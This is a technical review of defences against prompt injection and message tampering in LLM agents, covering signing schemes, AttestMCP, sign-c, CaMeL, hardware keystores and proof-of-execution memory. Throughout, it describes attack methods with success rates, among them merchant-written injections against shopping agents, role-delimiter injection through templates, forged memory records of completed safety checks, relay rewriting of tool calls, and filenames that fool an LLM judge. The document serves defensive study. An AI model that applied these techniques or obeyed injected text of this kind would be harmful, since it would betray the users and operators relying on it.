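Rajagopalan and Rao report 100% detection with no false positives across six categories of attack, which they call exhaustive: injection, obfuscation, gradual drift in meaning, false history, chains of tool calls, and replay. Their results table lists one representative attack per category and the mechanism that stops it, but not the number of trials, the models tested or the number of harmless requests behind the claim of zero false positives. They promise full details in appendices if the paper is accepted for publication.

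If each of the six categories had been tried once, detecting all six attacks would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 61%, at 95% confidence. Even this assumes that the attacks are a random sample of what an attacker might do, but the designers chose them.

The worked examples also rely less on cryptography than the summary suggests. In the injection example, a document tells the agent to search for a file of credentials. The first mechanism to block the search is a pattern that denies anything with "credential" in its name. The only check on drift in meaning, such as asking for "auth files" instead of credentials, is an inexact score of how far the request has moved from the original. A language model can supply this score. One table lists this layer as advisory, but another lists its guarantee as cryptographic.

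The results are therefore best read as a description of which mechanism should handle which attack. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, which sells the platform the scheme runs on, so an independent test would be especially useful.

A companion paper, Rajagopalan and Rao's *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), reports 100% recall and no false positives over 174 test cases. That test is more substantial, but it covers checks on the operations agents perform, such as tool calls, and does not measure whether signing a prompt stops a model from following hostile text. Its policy language also treats a missing policy as adding no restrictions, so a company that forgot to write one for account numbers would have no protection for them even if every signature check passed.

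### How many nonces to remember

A program can't store every nonce forever, so designers usually combine a nonce with a time limit and delete each nonce once its message has expired. The store then has to be large enough to hold the nonces from all the messages that arrive within the limit.

In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) present AttestMCP, an extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting models to outside tools. AttestMCP adds a server identifier, timestamp, nonce and authentication code to each message. The client remembers 1,000 nonces per server and rejects any message that is over 30 seconds old or repeats a stored nonce.

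At *r* messages a second, 30*r* messages are valid at any moment. The store can hold all their nonces only if

30*r* ≤ 1,000

or *r* is at most about 33. Maloyan and Namiot do not say what the client does when the store is full, and the consequences depend on that choice.

If the client deletes the oldest nonce to make room, it keeps each one for 1,000/*r* seconds. An attacker who recorded a message can replay it once its nonce is deleted, until the 30 seconds are up. At 100 messages a second, the client deletes each nonce after 10 seconds, leaving 20 seconds in which a replay would work. At 50 a second, a replay would work for 10 seconds. If the client rejects new messages instead, no replay gets through, but genuine messages fail until old nonces expire.

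So more than 1,000 messages within 30 seconds (about 33 a second), even in a short burst, would defeat the replay rule in the first case and interrupt the service in the second. One person's assistant would rarely reach that rate with a single tool server, but a gateway shared by a whole support team might. An attacker without the key can't easily create such a burst, provided that the client checks the authentication code before it stores the nonce.

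The repair takes little memory. At 100 messages a second, the client needs to store 3,000 nonces of 32 bytes each, or 96 kilobytes, and more if it accepts timestamps slightly in the future to allow for inaccurate clocks. The support assistant could avoid the problem by remembering only the last turn number it accepted in each session and requiring the next one to be higher.

### Falling back to unsigned messages

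An attacker who can't forge a signature may try a downgrade attack, which means removing the signature in the hope that the receiver still accepts unsigned messages from older software. AttestMCP guards against this by recording which servers have presented valid credentials. If one of them later connects without any, the client warns the user.

A warning is weaker than a refusal, and this one depends on an earlier connection, because a client has no record of a server it has never contacted. During migration, AttestMCP defaults to a permissive mode that accepts unsigned servers with a warning. If most servers never adopt signing, users will see that warning constantly and may stop reading it.

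Maloyan and Namiot tested AttestMCP on 847 attack scenarios, and average attack success fell from 52.8% to 12.4%. The extension also labels requests that come from servers and restricts the flow of data between servers, so the whole reduction cannot be attributed to signing. The success rate of cross-server attacks fell from 61.3% to 8.7%. In a separate comparison, that rate was 31.7% when the user had to approve cross-server transfers, which is AttestMCP's default, and 8.7% when the client forbade them. Agents completed only 61.8% of their tasks under the ban, compared with 94.2% with no restriction. If the 8.7% in the main test also came from a ban, more cross-server attacks would succeed under the default setting than in that test.

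With AttestMCP, attacks in ordinary retrieved content still succeeded 18.4% of the time. A server with valid credentials can pass on a hostile web page with a correct authentication code. The researchers did not test attacks designed to get around AttestMCP.

### Signing the model's tool calls

An intermediary can also change what comes back from the model. Many developers use relays, which forward their requests to a model provider at a lower price or from a region where the provider does not operate. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 428 relays, of which nine inserted code into responses and 17 accessed login details that the surveyors had planted.

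The researchers built a relay that changes a single tool call after the model has written it, then has the same model reword the surrounding text to match. When agents fixed bugs in Django, a widely used web framework, their patches failed a hidden security test in 69.0% of runs with this relay, compared with 10.5% when the relay changed nothing. In a larger set of programming problems, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the attacker's change. Safety training cannot prevent this, because the change happens after the model has finished.

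Their defence, sign-c, puts one program in front of the model at the provider and another beside the agent. For conversation *s* and turn *t*, the provider's program signs

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, *H*(κ(*q*)), *H*(κ(*c*))⟩

Here *q* is the request, *c* is the part of the response that the agent will act on, *H* is a hash function and κ is a canonical encoding. The agent's program recomputes *b* from the request it sent and the response it received, and passes on the tool call only if the signature matches. Including the request prevents the relay from attaching a genuine response to a different request. The agent's program also signs the outgoing request so that the provider can detect changes to it.

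Relays often reorder fields, remove spaces or join up a response that arrived in pieces, and any of these changes would invalidate a signature over the raw bytes. The researchers therefore sign only the tool calls in order, with their identifiers, names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped writing. This allows harmless reformatting while still detecting any change to what the agent does.

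To prevent a downgrade, the agent's program must be set up in advance to expect signed responses from the provider. It can't get this information through the relay, which could falsely report that the provider doesn't sign. The program either fetches the key and the signing policy directly from the provider's website or has them built in when the developer installs it. It then treats a missing signature as a failure. The relay can still block messages, but the developer will notice.

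On AgentDojo with Claude Opus 4.6, the dishonest relay redirected the agent in 74.6% of cases without the defence and in none with sign-c. The checks added 0.0167% to the response time and rejected no honest traffic. Under attack, agents completed 0 to 19 percentage points fewer of the users' tasks than they did with no attack, depending on the environment. A drop is expected because a rejected response leaves the agent without its next step.

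The zero is convincing because it follows from the scheme's design, but it applies only to changes made after the model wrote its response. If the customer's letter leads the model to call a tool, the provider will sign that call like any other. The signature also doesn't cover ordinary prose, so if the support assistant returns its draft as plain text, a relay could insert a false sentence without invalidating the signature. The draft is covered if the assistant submits it as an argument to a "save reply" tool.

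### Hostile text that arrives before signing

A signature protects a message only after it is signed. If a model writes the message after reading something hostile, the software may sign the attacker's version. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens when one agent passes a user's requirements to others. Each of the study's artificial business tasks had three settings to choose and two mandatory requirements. An "orchestrator" model read the request and passed the requirements on. Two other models proposed values for the settings, and a "merger" model made the final decision.

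The most elaborate way of passing on the requirements is a manifest. For each requirement, the orchestrator quotes the sentence it came from and writes a condition that a program can test, such as a maximum total for two settings. A program discards any item whose quotation does not appear in the request. It then encodes the manifest in a canonical form with a task identifier and a nonce, and signs it. Before a decision takes effect, another program tests it against every condition. If the decision fails, the merger gets one chance to correct it. If the corrected decision also fails, the system does nothing.

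The study compares six versions, or arms. The main measure is the unsafe commit, which means that a decision took effect although it broke at least one of the user's requirements. These are the rates for Qwen3-8B, with 48 tasks in each cell:

| Arm | How the requirements travel | No attack | Changed in transit | Hostile line in the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Free-text summary, no check | 62.5% | 91.7% | 83.3% |
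| J | Structured JSON, no check | 56.2% | 91.7% | 79.2% |
| JL | Structured JSON, and a language model checks the decision | 18.8% | 52.1% | Not tested |
| M | Unsigned manifest, and a program checks the decision | 14.6% | 79.2% | 41.7% |
| MS | As M, but signed | 14.6% | 0.0% | 37.5% |
| MSO | As MS, but with a manifest known to be correct | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not tested |

Without an attack, M and MS did equally well, so their large advantage over free text and JSON came from the program that checks the decision. When a relay changed a requirement in transit, the program enforced the altered requirement in the unsigned arm (M) but rejected the manifest in the signed arm (MS), where the system abstained in 97.9% of runs. No task succeeded in those runs, so an attacker who can alter messages in transit could still stop the work.

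The last column shows the results when the researchers added one line, before signing, to the request that the orchestrator read. The line withdrew a requirement, rewrote it or told the orchestrator to leave it out. Unsafe commits in the signed arm rose from 14.6% (7 of 48 tasks) to 37.5% (18 tasks). In the matching unsigned arm they reached 41.7% (20 tasks), but a difference of two tasks could easily be chance.

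All 18 unsafe commits in the signed arm had a manifest that was already wrong when the software signed it. The rule about quotations did not help, because the hostile line was now part of the request and could be quoted.

Two other models did worse. The rate in the signed arm rose from 11.1% to 63.9% on gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% on Gemma-4-12B. The unsigned arm reached 80.6% on gpt-oss-20b. Both arms used the same manifests, and Chen and colleagues attribute the gap between them to variation in the later models' responses rather than to signing.

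A stronger signature made no difference in this study, which originally used an authentication code with one shared key. Chen and colleagues later re-signed the stored manifests with Ed25519, a digital signature scheme, using a separate key for each orchestrator, and repeated 832 checks. Every verdict was the same, and all 129 signed manifests from the tests with the hostile line passed again.

The problem has to be fixed before signing, and Chen and colleagues wrote a set of checks for that stage. For example, the software should keep the user's own words separate from forwarded text, and it should refuse to sign if the request contains a word such as "must" that no item in the manifest accounts for. When applied to the recorded runs, the checks blocked every unsafe commit that the hostile line had caused. They also refused 45.8% of harmless requests on Qwen3-8B, 11.1% on gpt-oss-20b and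 22.2% on Gemma-4-12B. Some of those requests would have failed anyway, so the share of tasks completed correctly fell by at most 8.3 percentage points. The researchers call these results a best case because they based some of the word lists on the attacks.

The payments company can protect its rule on account numbers from this danger by taking the rule from a policy file that no customer can edit. The risk is greater if one model summarises the customer's letter and a second drafts the reply, because the company could then put its valid signature on a summary containing the claim that the customer has approval to receive the number.

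### A signed payment for the wrong product

The same problem affects the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which lets a software agent shop for a user and already uses signatures to authorise payments. The user signs an intent, which describes what to buy. The merchant signs a cart, and the user's wallet signs a payment for that cart. Every party can check that nobody altered the transaction. AP2's security document says that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible", and the protocol relies on limits in the signed documents, such as a price range, to contain the damage.

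Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, attacked the protocol's sample shopping agent through product descriptions, which the merchant writes. That agent handles purchases that the user confirms, and it leaves the limits empty. Each of their three attacks affects a different step:

| Attack | What the description does | Success rate | What their defence does |
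|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Tells the agent to look up another user's payment methods | 90% | Blocks it |
| Branded Whisper | Tells the agent to change the cart, for example by adding an item | 56% | Blocks it |
| Selection Whisper | Claims that the cheaper product is discontinued and a dearer one replaces it | 73.3% | Asks the user to confirm |

The rates are for the researchers' most refined wording, tested on small Gemini models that the sample agents use by default or are due to move to. The third attack's rate is from the newer model, and the attack succeeded only 23.3% of the time on the older one. It worked to some extent on all 17 Google models tested, but succeeded only 1.2% of the time on one of the two models from other companies.

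The lookup in the first attack happens before there is a cart, so none of the later signatures can cover it. Louck and colleagues' defence, A-VIP, withholds the user's identifier from the agent. The agent requests a payment token using only its session number, and the wallet matches that number to the user. The token works once, for one cart and one merchant.

For the second attack, the defence records the products and prices the merchant displayed. A program rejects the cart if it contains an item that was never shown, a different price, too many units, or an incorrect total. Both defences compare structured data and ignore how the merchant worded the attack. They blocked no legitimate purchases in the tests.

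Such a program cannot detect the third attack. The more expensive product was listed at the price in the cart, the merchant is genuine, and the user asked for something of that kind. Only the reason for choosing it was false, and no signed document records that reason. A-VIP therefore asks the user to confirm when the agent picks the more expensive of two matching products and the user has set no budget. The user then sees the choice, but will still approve the purchase if they believe the merchant's claim about the cheaper product.

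## Enforcing the rule outside the model

The program that checked the shopping cart never read the merchant's description, so nothing in the description could affect the check. The payments company's disclosure rule has so far been a sentence in the prompt, but the company can enforce it in the same way by writing it as code. The rule then holds wherever the code runs, whether or not the model would have followed it.

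Code can enforce the rule when software renders the prompt, when a gateway forwards it, when the model requests a tool call, and when the application sends a reply or stores a record of the work.

### Why SQL injection is a poor guide

Developers can fully prevent SQL injection by using parameterised queries. The application sends the database a command with gaps and supplies the values separately, so the database never runs a value as a command. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argued that language models may never have an equivalent defence.

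A database engine processes commands and values differently, so a defence can enforce the boundary between them, but a language model has no such boundary. Detecting attacks, marking untrusted text and training models to favour instructions can all help, but David C regards them as attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks.

The article compares the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged attacker tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually repair such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and therefore recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of looking for a complete fix. If a business can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may need to avoid using a language model for that task.

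The main recommendation is to use deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that gives the same answer every time, to restrict what the system can do. David C also likes the rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. The customer is not allowed to see the other party's account number, so under this rule the assistant would lose access to it once the letter entered the prompt. The company should also log failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts and the early failures may reveal them.

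The argument is strong for a single model that reads everything in one prompt, but weaker for a whole application, because developers can build something close to a parameterised query around the model.

### Rendering the prompt

Software that renders a prompt can control what an outsider's text turns into. Nameless tokenization does this strictly, by preventing text from becoming a reserved token. Many applications have only a template engine, which inserts values into gaps in a fixed text. Handlebars is a popular engine and the default format for prompt templates in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel. If the developer puts double braces around a gap, Handlebars escapes the value for HTML by replacing angle brackets and a few other characters with codes. With triple braces, it inserts the value unchanged.

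Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, examined whether the escaping also protects prompts. The answer depends on the characters in the role markers, or delimiters:

| Style of delimiter | Share that survives escaping |
|---|---|
| ChatML, Llama-3 and XML-style tags | 0% |
| Llama-2 | 33% |
| "Human:" and "Assistant:" | 100% |
| Markdown headings | 100% |

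Handlebars replaces the angle brackets that the first group relies on, but leaves colons, square brackets and hash signs unchanged because they pose no danger in a web page.

Rashidi then ran 5,760 trials on four models. On GPT-4o mini, escaping cut the success rate of attacks with Llama-3 delimiters from 56% to 12% when the goal was to make the model abandon its task. Attacks with "Human:" and "Assistant:" succeeded every time, with or without escaping, and attacks with no delimiters succeeded about 90% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every attack. Each combination of model, delimiter and escaping had only 48 trials, so the differences between delimiter styles are rough estimates.

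Rashidi sent each prompt as one user message, so the delimiters reached the models as ordinary text. Escaping could matter more on a server that converts copied markers into reserved tokens. Escaping would not affect the look-alike line in the customer's letter, because that line contains only letters, digits, colons and full stops.

### Checks at the gateway

In the signing example, the gateway was a possible attacker. A gateway that the company runs and trusts can instead serve as a checkpoint. It can check which application sent a request, which tools the agent is trying to use and how many calls the agent has made. None of these checks requires understanding the letter.

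In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) put checks of this kind in front of a tool that signs documents and software changes. The operator lists the tools and types of argument that each agent may use, and a program rejects anything else in under a millisecond. In their tests, a session also expired after 300 seconds and allowed at most 15 signatures. An injected instruction therefore can't make the agent call an unlisted tool or sign documents endlessly, but it can still make the agent misuse a listed tool within the quota.

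Sambrook and Sovio narrow this gap when the operator knows in advance which document the agent should sign. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the operator gives the program a hash of that document. The program then signs only that document, and the agent cannot access the tool that sets the hash.

The payments company can't know the text of a reply in advance, but it knows who should receive it. It can set the recipient to the address on the case before the assistant reads the letter. If the letter then asks for a copy to go to another address, the program blocks the copy, which a ranking of instructions alone would not have done.

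### Where an argument came from

The operator usually can't set every argument in advance, but a program can check where each one came from. In *CapLite* (2026), a model plans the tool calls from the user's request and the tool descriptions. Before any call that changes something, a program checks that each sensitive argument, such as a recipient, exactly matches a value in the request. An audit of 25,452 test runs found no call that broke this policy. This shows that the program applied the policy correctly, but the policy may not have prevented every kind of harm.

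An exact match with the request is too strict for many tasks. For example, a staff member may ask the assistant to reply to "the customer" without giving an address. *ROPE* (2026) therefore sets a rule for each sensitive argument at the start of a task. The rule may require the value to come from the prompt, or it may also allow a named source or a record. A model that reads only trusted input helps set the rules, and code enforces them. If the rule requires the address in the customer record, the program won't accept a new one written in the customer's letter.

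*ROPE* always allows tools that only read, while *CapLite* also checks web addresses, because fetching an address that an attacker chose can do harm. For example, the address could contain the account number, which the attacker's server would receive when the agent opened the page.

### CaMeL

*ROPE* does not fix the order of tool calls. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates control flow from untrusted data. Control flow means which tools the agent calls and in what order. The design builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to use two models, only one of which may plan actions. It works as follows:

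1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program. It never sees documents or tool results.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores each result in a variable.
3. If the program needs something from untrusted text, such as a date in a letter, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools, and its answer also goes into a variable.
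4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs the developer's security policies, which can reject the call because of those labels.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension of CaMeL, calls these labels capabilities and explains that the policies are themselves Python functions.

For the support assistant, the program might fetch the case file, have the quarantined model draft a reply from it, and save the draft. The letter can affect the wording of the draft, but it can't add a line to the program that looks up another account. This is the closest equivalent to a parameterised query, with the program as the command and the letter as a value.

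The letter can still affect which part of the program runs. For example, a customer can trigger a step that opens a refund case by asking for a refund, if the program includes that step. An attacker can also make the quarantined model return a false value, and only the policies can stop the program from passing that value to a permitted tool.

Some tasks don't fit this design. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes tasks in which the untrusted data specifies the required actions, so nobody can write the program in advance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example from a rerun of CaMeL without policies. The privileged model was asked to read a file and follow its instructions exactly, and it wrote a loop that could call any tool the file named. The interpreter followed the program correctly, but the file's author could choose the actions.

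### How well CaMeL works

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where one agent hands parts of a task to others. They divided the tools in AgentDojo among several agents and ran 949 attacked tasks per model. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
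| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

In each of the few attacks that succeeded when every agent ran CaMeL, one agent put untrusted text into its instructions to another, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. The researchers' extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

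These fixed attacks were too weak to show any benefit from CaMeL on GPT-5.5, which resisted them all without it. The better reason to trust the design is that an attacker's wording can't add a step to a program the interpreter already has.

That protection makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. Switching to multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for those two models. The developers also had to document the format of every tool's output, because the privileged model writes code to handle results it never receives.

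Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without security policies, so their results say little about false values in permitted calls. Choi and colleagues tested that danger with their forged records on GPT-5.2:

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| IsolateGPT, which plans first and then carries out the plan | 40.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with policies, normal mode | 23.1% |
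| Progent, which checks tool calls against rules | 22.2% |
| CaMeL with policies, strict mode | 0.0% |

The policies made little difference in normal mode because of a bug. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool result, the value lost the label marking it as untrusted, so the policies let it through. Strict mode also tracks indirect influence, such as when an untrusted value determines which branch of the program runs.

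*The LLMbda Calculus* reports the same trade-off in its reruns. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. Turning the policies on blocked every attack, but the agents completed far fewer tasks. A low attack success rate for CaMeL therefore means little without the policy settings and the task success rate.

### Keys in hardware

If the company signs its control headers, it has to protect the private key. An agent that can read the key file can be led to reveal the key. A hardware keystore, such as a smart card or a security chip, avoids this by creating the key inside the device and never releasing it. Software sends the device a document and gets back a signature.

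The hardware can't verify that the company wanted a given signature, so an agent with a valid session can still use it to sign the wrong document. Sambrook and Sovio added the scope, quota and hash checks to address this.

They also tried to break the session itself with four kinds of probe:

| Probe | What stopped it |
|---|---|
| Reusing a one-time key from an earlier session | The program accepts each key once |
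| Changing one byte of the encrypted session token | The token fails its authentication check |
| Replacing the stored user request after the session starts | The program locks the request |
| Signing more often than the quota allows | The program counts the signatures |

Each probe ran 20 times, and none of the 80 attempts succeeded. The checks are exact, however, so repeating a probe 20 times shows little more than running it once. No language model took part, so the probes did not test whether an injected instruction could get a wrong document signed within a valid session. Sambrook and Sovio also exclude attacks by a compromised operating system, physical attacks on the device, and attempts to learn the key from timing.

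In other tests, which included agents, the attack success rate fell from 18.1% to zero across 144 attacked runs with three models. The hash check blocked the substituted documents, and attempts to steal the key failed because there was no key file to read. These tests used software that imitates a hardware keystore. Integration tests also passed on a real security chip, but the researchers did not repeat the attacks on it.

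In all these runs, the operator had supplied the hash beforehand. If nobody knows the document in advance, the system asks a person to approve the signature. It also uses a language model to judge whether the request fits the user's original instruction. With the hash check and human approval turned off, this judge blocked every attempt to sign "appendix_b.txt" instead of "contract.txt". When the attacker named the substitute "contract_v2_final_approved.txt", the judge blocked none of 60 attempts. Forged structure can also mislead a second model used as a guard, so adding one is not the same as enforcing the rule in code.

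### The disclosure rule as code

The support assistant's rule could become a check on outgoing replies. Suppose the other party's account number is 40718265. Before a reply goes to the customer, a program removes all spaces and hyphens from the text and blocks it if those eight digits appear in a row. The company could also redact the number before it builds the prompt, as Zhu's software did with the fake credential. The two measures catch different disclosures:

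| What would reach the customer | Check on the reply | Redaction of the account field |
|---|---|---|
| 40718265, or 4071-8265 | Stops it | Stops it |
| The number spelled out in words | Misses it | Stops it |
| Half the digits in one paragraph and half in another | Misses it | Stops it |
| Only the last four digits | Misses it | Stops it |
| "Yes, that is correct", when the letter suggests the right number | Misses it | Leaves the model to guess |
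| The number copied from a free-text note in the case file | Stops it | Misses it |
| The other party's name and employer | Misses it | Misses it |

A partial disclosure can be serious. An eight-digit number has 100 million possible values, and knowing the last four digits reduces that to 10,000. A customer who gets truthful answers to 27 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can work out the number, because 27 such answers can distinguish 2<sup>27</sup>, or about 134 million, values. None of those answers would contain a digit for the program to find. Rashidi acknowledges a related weakness in his scoring, which counted a leak only if the exact secret appeared in the reply.

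The company could extend the check to number words and short groups of digits, but it would then block more ordinary replies. A date or a payment of £8,265 also contains four digits in a row. A rule against any eight-digit number would block many case references.

Redaction also covers paraphrases, but it removes the number only from the places the software searches, so the company should also search free-text notes, attachments and tool results. The check on the reply is then a useful backup.

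Some replies need to include the customer's own account number. The model can write a placeholder, and the software can fill it in from the verified customer's record after the check. An injected instruction might make the model put the placeholder in a strange sentence, but it can't change whose number appears.

### Records of completed safety steps

Agents also rely on stored notes about earlier work. Suppose the company requires a fraud check before it releases details of a payment. An attacker who can write to the agent's memory could add a false record of a completed check, and the agent might then skip the check. In Han's trials, a false history like this in memory had more effect than any label on a message.

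Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, keep a separate ledger of the safety steps that software has actually carried out. Only the code that performs a step can write to the ledger. For each event it computes

*m*<sub>*i*</sub> = HMAC<sub>*k*</sub>(*a*<sub>*i*</sub> ‖ *x*<sub>*i*</sub> ‖ *s*<sub>*i*</sub> ‖ *m*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)

where *a* is the action, *x* is what it applied to, *s* is the step number and *k* is a secret key. The codes form a chain like Rajagopalan and Rao's, so someone without the key can't insert or change an event unnoticed. When the agent wants to skip a safety step, a program checks the chain and looks for a matching event. If it finds none, it carries out the step.

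The researchers compared this with SENTINEL, a filter that removes notes with suspicious wording. They reworded the false notes to avoid the filter and ran 300 trials per model:

| Model | No defence | SENTINEL | Proof-of-Execution Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 99% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 44% | 0% |

The attacks worked better on the more capable models, apparently because those models interpreted the hints in the reworded notes correctly. Signing the notes gave no protection because the attacker was assumed to control a plugin with permission to write notes.

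These forgeries were adapted to SENTINEL, not the ledger, so the zeros show mainly that wording no longer matters. Rahman and Kim also tried three attacks on the ledger check itself. One added a false event without the key, another relied on a real check of a different source, and the third claimed that the source was exempt from checking. All three failed, but the first two succeeded against a simpler version of the ledger that ignored the chain and the subject of each event.

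The ledger never stopped an agent from skipping a step that had really been done. With 1,000 events, the lookup took 1.46 milliseconds, or 0.12% of the time for one model call, although the researchers kept the ledger in memory and did not measure the overhead of durable storage. If the fraud check is quick and cheap, the company could run it every time, which was just as secure in the tests and needs no ledger.

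The method protects only the decisions that a developer connects to it. An old event permits skipping indefinitely unless the developer adds an expiry date, which matters if a payment's fraud status can change. The published events have no field for the outcome, so the company would have to ensure that a failed fraud check does not count as permission. The work is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

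### Code cannot judge meaning

None of these checks can verify that a reply is true. The customer's letter could lead the assistant to write that the company accepts liability for the payment. The assistant could send that reply to the right person, include no account number and use only permitted tools.

The scoring of tool calls in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) has the same limitation. Writing a file has a severity of 3, sending an email 5 and running a system command 8. The score depends only on the tool, so writing a false statement to a file scores 3 however much damage the statement could do. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four separately designed defences left much the same cases unsolved, such as when a user tells the agent to make whatever payment a document requests. The program can trace the amount to the document but can't determine whether the bill is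 legitimate.

The usual reply is that code can limit the consequences of an attack without understanding the text. If the assistant can issue at most 20 refunds a day of up to £50 each, a day of successful attacks costs at most £1,000 in refunds. If it can reply only to the customer on the case, it can't send messages to thousands of strangers. Such limits also work against attacks nobody has thought of yet. In Han's trials, tool, file and network restrictions stopped 234 attacks whose instructions the models had followed.

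This answer is convincing for money, deletions and recipients, which a program can count or compare. It is less convincing for words, because one false promise or identifying detail can cause most of the harm. The company can keep sensitive details out of the prompt and have a staff member read each reply before it goes out, but that person must then make the judgement that the code cannot.

### Tired reviewers and lost work

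People approve requests less carefully when they see too many of them. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* models this with the chance that a reviewer catches a forbidden call:

*h* = 0.9 · max(0.3, 1 − 0.3*L*) · 0.93<sup>*k*</sup>

Here *L* is the average number of harmless requests for approval per task, and *k* is the number of earlier attempts by the attacker plus earlier requests in the same run. A fresh reviewer catches 90% of forbidden calls. When *L* is 1 and *k* is 10, the reviewer catches about 30%. These numbers are assumptions for a simulation, not measurements of real reviewers, but they illustrate why a company should reserve approval for rare and serious actions and let code handle the rest.

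Rules in code can also block legitimate work. How much depends on the rules and the setting, as results for Progent show:

| Setting | Attack success rate | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, as *NOMOS* (2026) cites from Progent's developers | From 39.9% to 1.0% | 3 points fewer tasks completed |
| A second comparison in *NOMOS* | From 46.5% to 5.6% | 16.7 points fewer tasks completed |
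| Command-line tasks, tested by Nguyen and colleagues | No measurable improvement | 64–75% fewer tasks completed on three of four models |

Progent's developers also report that a version with hand-written rules stopped every attack on AgentDojo. In the command-line tests, a simplified gate based on CaMeL's principles also left the attack success rate about the same. Nguyen and colleagues limit both conclusions to their own adaptations. Part of the difficulty may be that a command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, so a rule about which tools an agent may use hardly restricts what the agent can do.

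The checks usually add little delay. In Sambrook and Sovio's system, a signature took about 10 milliseconds with the imitation keystore and 350 with the real chip. But the judge model added about a second and handled fewer than one request per second, however many agents were waiting.

### Gaps in the configuration

Code outside the model enforces its configuration exactly, even when that configuration is wrong. Sambrook and Sovio warn that a developer's ordinary tools can use the hardware keystore directly, without passing through any of their checks. If the agent can run commands on the same machine, and the direct and checked routes share a key, it can get a signature without any program checking the request. The company should use a separate key for each route and keep the direct route off machines that the agent can reach.

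Labels can also disappear when data changes form. An agent might save an untrusted web page to a file and read it back as a trusted local document. Sambrook and Sovio's agents could not do this because they had no tool for writing files, but many useful agents have one. To preserve the label, the software would have to store it with the file.

*CapLite* classifies tools by the verbs in their names and descriptions, and by default refuses to run any tool it can't classify, so a new tool may fail until someone adds it to the rules. For the payments company, having staff report a refused call is much better than giving a new tool unrestricted access to account numbers.

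The company can test most of these rules without a model by sending forbidden calls straight to the program that should reject them. It should repeat the tests whenever someone adds a tool or changes a policy. The tests should cover every route to the data, because the program's checks protect only the routes that pass through them.
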